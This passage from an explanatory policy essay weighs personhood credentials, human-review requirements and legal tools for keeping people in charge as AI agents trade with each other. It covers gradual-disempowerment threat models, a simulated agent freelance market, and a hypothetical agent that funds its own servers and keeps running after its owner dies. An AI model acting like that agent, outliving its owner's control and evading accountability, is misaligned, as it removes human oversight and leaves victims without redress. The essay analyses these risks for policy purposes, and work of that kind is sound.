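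Supporters of personhood credentials reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Adler and colleagues argue that CAPTCHAs no longer stop capable AI and that strict identity checks reveal too much personal information for many purposes. If platforms can't get anonymous proof that a user is a person, they may ask everyone for a passport. The age checks support this argument, since many websites that had to verify ages chose systems that collect face images and identity documents. Buterin accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve important problems, so the dispute is mainly about whether to insist on exactly one identity per person.

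The main designs distribute the costs differently:

| Design | What others may learn or keep | Who may be left out | Who can cut a worker off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document photo and selfie | Name, birth date, face and device details, sometimes shared with several companies | People without accepted documents | The platform or the checking company |
| Repeated face checks | A series of face images and times | People the software often fails to recognize | The platform |
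| Iris scan with World ID | A split iris code; platforms learn little | People far from an Orb, or where regulators have stopped the scans | World |
| State wallet with anonymous tokens | The state may learn who gets tokens; sites learn little | Non-residents and people without a suitable phone | The state or the token issuer |
| Vouching network | Who knows whom | Newcomers with few contacts | Other members, by withholding support |
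| Pseudonym party | Who attended, if somebody recognizes them | People who can't attend | The organizers |

Anonymous credentials help less in paid work than on a forum, because the payer usually needs to know the recipient's name. The EU's DAC7 tax rules require platforms to report what sellers of personal services earn, along with their names, addresses and usually tax numbers. A personhood credential can still hide a freelancer's identity from clients and other platforms, but the marketplace that pays the freelancer needs their name and remains responsible for the report even if it hires another company to collect the details.

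## The argument that verification keeps human judgment in the loop

The costs to privacy and access would be easier to justify if verification did more than stop fake accounts. One hope is that, as agents trade with agents, a rule requiring a verified person at certain points will keep human judgment in economic decisions. The argument needs five premises:

1. Without intervention, agents trading with agents will displace human judgment from decisions that matter.
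2. Laws or platforms can require a person at chosen points.
3. A check can establish that a person is there.
4. That person will exercise judgment.
5. The requirement will survive competition from faster, cheaper markets that don't impose it.

The rule is unnecessary if the first premise is false, and it doesn't work if any of the others is false. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33%. But a rule can work for some decisions and fail for others.

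### Whether people would lose their say

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called the process in the first premise "gradual disempowerment". It does not require an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed people's work and taxes, and that this reason weakens as AI becomes better and cheaper at most tasks. A retailer that pays a manager to choose kettles may lose business to one that lets an agent choose, and each replacement looks sensible on its own. Companies that profit from the change can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier.

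*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, compares such a future to countries that rely on oil revenue and need little of their citizens' labor. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated, but a government that needs few taxpayers does have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 economic model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that has a more extreme result. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can reliably tell ordinary machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster ones take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on this inability to tell the machines apart, so a check that identified the machines would help more than one that identified people.

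Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out resistance. People react to what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore change politics long before anyone lost control. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss why people might fail to notice the problem and coordinate. But labor markets already offer examples of resistance, such as the Platform Work Directive. McGurk and Khachaturov mention another example, the disclosure rules and limits on making writers use AI that the Writers Guild of America West won.

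Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts the economic part of the argument. He argues that even if nobody can earn a wage, people will still own the capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn money themselves, governments can tax it. Davidson finds the scenario convincing mainly when the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its users didn't intend, or when a few people end up with most of the power. He also thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

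Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king neither sets the taxes nor decides how to spend them. People who live on investments also depend on the state to protect their property, whereas workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage. The comparison with the king has a weakness, since kings lost much of their power through obvious wars and revolutions.

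Checking that someone is human would do nothing about the concentration of power that Davidson fears, because a person who gains power by owning 10,000 agents would pass the check.

Davidson also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that these representatives would help only marginally, because companies and states pursue goals too. In its example, people start with 60% of the world's influence, and companies and states with 20% each. If AI doubles people's influence but triples that of companies and states, people's share falls to 50%, even though every representative is loyal.

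The first premise is easier to defend for ordinary purchases. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes by AI buyers can cancel out if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent. If many retailers use the same model and it undervalues a kettle, many shops stop stocking it at once, and prices no longer reflect what people want. Managers at different companies would probably make more varied mistakes.

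### Requiring a person

Governments can require a human to make certain decisions, as the Platform Work Directive does for closing a worker's account. But companies can rearrange the work so that an AI agent makes the real choice before the human decides. A retailer that stocks five of twenty kettles has 15,504 possible selections. If its agent submits one selection for approval, the manager can only approve or reject it.

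Lawmakers can look at which step determines the result, as the EU's Court of Justice did with Schufa's credit scores. A similar rule could require the manager to see all twenty kettles, although someone would have to check that the manager really considered them.

The third premise holds only for short periods. A live check can show that the enrolled person is present, but in remote work that person can hand the task back to an agent a moment later.

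The fourth premise is weaker, because people often defer to software, and even a conscientious reviewer needs information, time and the power to disagree. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct errors or introduce new ones, and the last decision should go to whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors. Hadfield and Koh thought this was probably a person at the time, but noted that better AI could reverse the order.

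That ratio settles the question only if accuracy is all that people want. If the manufacturer of a dropped kettle wants a hearing, the requirement has to protect the hearing, which a quick approval at the end won't do.

### The kettle order, stage by stage

The retailer's order for 500 reviews passes through several stages, and a rule could put a verified person at any of them:

| Where the person is | What the person decides | What remains for software |
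|---|---|---|
| Writing the retailer's instructions | The purpose, the budget and what makes a good kettle | Anything the instructions leave open |
| Approving the commission | Whether to buy 500 reviews on these terms | Who writes them and how they affect the choice |
| Making the review company's bid | The price and whether to subcontract | Which kettles to stock |
| Admitting reviewers | Who may take part | How to use their opinions |
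| Writing a review | What to say about one kettle | How much the review counts |
| Accepting the reviews | Which ones deserve payment | What the accepted reviews imply |
| Choosing the stock | Which kettles to sell, if the person can depart from the agent's proposal | Perhaps how to sort or summarize the reviews |
| Hearing an appeal | Whether to restock one kettle | The choices that nobody appeals |

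Suppose the platform verifies the reviewers perfectly. They are 500 different people, each is present, and each writes an honest opinion in their own words. The retailer's third agent then compares two of the kettles. Kettle A has an average rating of 4.6 stars and earns the retailer $3 per sale, while kettle B has 4.2 stars and earns $9. The agent scores each kettle as

stars + w × profit in dollars,

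where w is the weight it gives to profit. If w is 0.05, A wins by 4.75 to 4.65. If w is 0.1, B wins by 5.1 to 4.9. The reviews are the same in both cases, so whoever sets w chooses the kettle. The result changes at a weight of about 0.067.

If a manager chose the weight after seeing how it would affect the selection, a person made the important decision before the agent ran the comparison. If the manager only told the agent to "choose profitable kettles", the agent chose the weight. In that case, the 500 people supplied evidence, but neither they nor anyone at the retailer decided what to sell.

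Having a person decide wouldn't cost much in this case. At 20 seconds per review, a manager could read all 500 in about two hours and 47 minutes. At $30 an hour, that would cost $83, or about 8% of the $1,000 order. Documenting that people wrote the reviews would cost $150 at the 30 cents per review assumed earlier. The retailer might want both, but the documentation doesn't ensure that a person makes the decision.

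The cost becomes a problem when the retailer places many such orders. At 200 a day, reading all the reviews takes about 556 hours, a full day's work for 70 people. A competitor that lets its agent choose avoids that expense.

### When a cheaper market skips the requirement

The fifth premise is that the requirement would survive such a competitor. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to make it much easier to search for products and compare prices. Agents would presumably also make it easier to leave a platform with expensive rules.

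The departures can lead to more departures. Suppose a platform spends $1 million a year on its checks and spreads the cost over a million jobs, at $1 each. If 600,000 jobs move elsewhere and the platform's costs stay the same, the cost per remaining job rises to $2.50, which gives more clients a reason to leave.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated freelance market in which all the workers were AI agents. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve a skill. The agents' skills were hidden, but their reputations were public and depended mostly on recent work. The platform acted for the clients and chose winners by reputation and price. In one experiment, eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Each round had 16 jobs, and no agent could do more than three at once.

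Seven of the eight models earned more than both fixed strategies. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of the market with winning bids that averaged only 55% of the client's budget. The researchers then changed the platform's rules:

- Revealing the previous round's winning prices led agents to undercut each other. Across many versions of the simulation, winning bids late in the run averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret.
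- Paying for quality instead of a flat fee raised the clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale.
- Letting each agent do more jobs at once concentrated work among the agents with the best reputations. A greater variety of jobs spread it out again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one participant gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64.

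None of the experiments included a requirement for human review, but the platform's scoring rule shows how such a requirement might fare. Apart from some random variation, the score in the main experiments was proportional to

reputation^0.6 / price^0.4.

Suppose human review makes a bid 50% more expensive. To match a cheaper rival's score, the bidder needs about 1.31 times the rival's reputation (1.5^(2/3)). If the rival's reputation is 0.6 out of 1, the bidder needs 0.79. If it is 0.8, the bidder would need 1.05, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. The researchers also tried a market in which price had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.4, where the bidder would need 38 times the rival's reputation.

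A seller who pays for human review will usually lose work to good, cheap agents unless clients pay extra for the review or every seller has to pay for it.

A simulation can show which way a market moves when one rule changes, because the researchers can keep everything else the same. The effects on prices and client benefit also persisted when Chiu and colleagues changed how the platform scored bids, tracked reputations and improved skills. But the study can't predict how many real clients would leave a market with human checks, and Chiu and colleagues describe it as a testbed, not a forecast. The simulation had no human workers or buyers, no second platform to move to, no disputes and no computing costs, and its models are no longer the best available.

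They also suggest, without testing it, that perfect, free verification would make reputations unnecessary and leave agents to compete only on price. They mean verifying the work, for example by running tests on code, not the worker. Still, this could weaken the case for human checks, since a client who can test the result has less need to know who produced it.

### Making it costly to leave

Companies stay in regulated markets partly because they benefit from it. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm usually has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it. In 2025 they found that AI agents had no comparable identity and registration system. They suggest that governments might also restrict some agents to approved platforms or ways of doing business.

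Suppose a registered market requires the $83 human review but guarantees that the retailer can recover its $1,000 if the reviews never arrive. An unregistered market requires no human review but gives the retailer no way to recover the money. Leaving the registered market saves the retailer money on average if the chance of losing the $1,000 in the unregistered one is below 8.3%. Courts and escrow could therefore keep careful buyers in the registered market, but a buyer who trusts the unregistered market's sellers would still leave.

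Lawmakers can also apply the requirement to the retailer instead of the platform. If a country requires a person to choose which kettles its shops sell, the retailer can't avoid the rule by having its agent buy reviews abroad. This approach works best for physical goods and companies with local offices, and worst when agents in different countries trade data or software and no customer sees the transaction.

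Much of the fifth premise therefore depends on institutions that have little to do with scanning faces or issuing credentials.

### Other ways to keep people responsible

Governments have other tools for keeping people involved, and the same question applies to each of them: what does a person actually decide?

| Tool | What a person decides | Where a personhood check helps | Where it adds nothing |
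|---|---|---|---|
| Liability of principals | How much freedom to give an agent | Stopping a banned individual from returning under a new name | When the principal is a registered company |
| A licensed professional's signature | Whether the work is good enough to sign | Showing that the license holder is the one signing | Showing that the signer read the work |
| Disclosure that a party is an AI | Whether to deal with it | Letting people show that they are not AI | When both parties are agents |
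| Registration of agents | Whether to put an agent to work in one's own name | Stopping one owner from posing as many | When the register already checks legal identity |
| Obligations placed on AI systems | What a court orders after harm occurs | Confirming who a human claimant is, in some cases | When the agent acts |

Liability gives the principal a reason to keep people where they prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Suppose the manager's $83 review reduces the chance of a $10,000 loss by one percentage point. The review saves $100 on average, so a retailer that has to bear the whole loss will pay for it even if no rule requires it. A competitor with the same liability gains nothing by skipping the review. If the law makes the retailer pay only half the loss, the review saves it $50, which is less than the review costs, so the retailer removes the manager.

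Hadfield and Koh think it would be difficult to make principals liable for everything their agents do. The law rarely holds people responsible for what they could not foresee or prevent, and users may give agents instructions as broad as "make $1 million". Lawmakers would probably have to write new rules, and strict ones could discourage people from using agents even for harmless tasks.

Licensed professionals such as doctors and engineers have more to lose than an anonymous reviewer. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that laws requiring a licensed person to take responsibility preserve some demand for human work, even if AI does the work just as well. But a firm can use the professional mainly to take the blame, which they call "liability laundering". Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in fields such as law or finance may need something like a license too. People would then judge the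 agent before it started work and let it handle individual cases on its own.

**Disclosure** gives the other side a choice but does not put a person in charge of the agent. A reviewer who learns that the client is an AI can decline the job. If the disclosure goes only to the review company's agent, no person is informed.

Registration connects an agent to someone who can be held responsible for it. Governments as well as markets have long used identity systems. Hadfield and Koh mention that China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE to help with taxes, forced labor and conscription. Designers of agent registries have to decide how long to keep records of bad behavior. If an owner can delete an agent's record and start again, honest agents gain little from having a good record. Linking the record to a verified owner would prevent this, but one accident could then hurt the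 owner for years.

Obligations on AI systems are meant for cases in which nobody can find the owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A rule that every agent must have a human sponsor fails in this case, and also when the sponsor hides behind anonymous companies.

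One proposal is to treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it is conscious. Maritime law offers a precedent, because a court can seize a ship when its owner is abroad or unknown. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order its software shut down.

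But a ship is usually worth a lot, while an agent may own almost nothing. If an agent causes $5,000 of damage and has $200, the victim gets $200 unless the law required a deposit or insurance in advance. Shutting the agent down also changes little if somebody has copied its software. And the only human decision is the court's, which comes after the harm.

Giving AI systems their own legal status could also speed up the process in the first premise. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called "A-corps" for AI agents, considers the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. It answers that governments could tax them and that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as governments respond to voters, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep doing so once they no longer need people's work.

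### Where it is enough to count people

The case for personhood checks is stronger without the fourth premise. Some arrangements require only a count of people, and a uniqueness check can help with that even if it can't show how carefully anyone thinks.

Voting is one case where verification could keep human judgment in the loop. The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a part in evaluating automated systems, but the workers on an online platform may never have met. They could elect representatives using an anonymous credential that gives each person one vote. Without it, someone running 400 of a platform's 1,000 accounts with AI agents could nearly decide the election. With it, those agents get no votes, and a worker who asks an AI how to vote can still ignore its advice.

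Proof of personhood could also protect public payments from fake recipients. If AI takes over much of the work, a government could tax the profits and give everyone an equal share. A $10 million fund would pay a million people $10 each. If 100,000 fake recipients joined, each real person would get $9.09 and the people behind the fakes would collect about $909,000. Nobody has to show good judgment to receive the money, so a check at enrollment and an occasional renewal may be enough. But the money must reach an account the recipient controls, because on Idena the operators kept most of the rewards.

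A personhood credential can't make a government pay. *Position* therefore urges lawmakers to adopt such taxes before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. A credential also can't identify the people who need help most. *How to Count AIs* suggests focusing on those who lose their jobs to automation, which would require evidence about their work.

Leibo and colleagues worry that once proof of being human becomes valuable, poor people might sell their credentials to wealthy AI systems, and others might then distrust poor people in general, including those who never sold anything. They also fear that a person's standing could come to depend on passing a scan. The scan confirms that someone is unique, which they call a "thin technical act", and is no substitute for treating that person with respect.

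Supporters could also reserve certain decisions for people chosen at random. Suppose a platform draws 12 verified members to hear appeals against its automated decisions, gives them the files and enough time, and has to follow the majority. Uniqueness matters because nobody should be able to improve their chances of being drawn by opening more accounts, but the system can tolerate some failures. If one operator secretly controls 10% of the accounts, the chance of getting a majority of at least seven seats is about one in 20,000. If the operators who held about 40% of Idena's accounts had worked together, their chance would have been about 16%.

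Such a panel can meet all the conditions of judgment, but it is slow. If 12 people each spend two hours on a case at $15 an hour, the case costs $360. That is far too much to spend on a dispute over a $2 review, but not on a rule that decides which of a platform's workers get paid.
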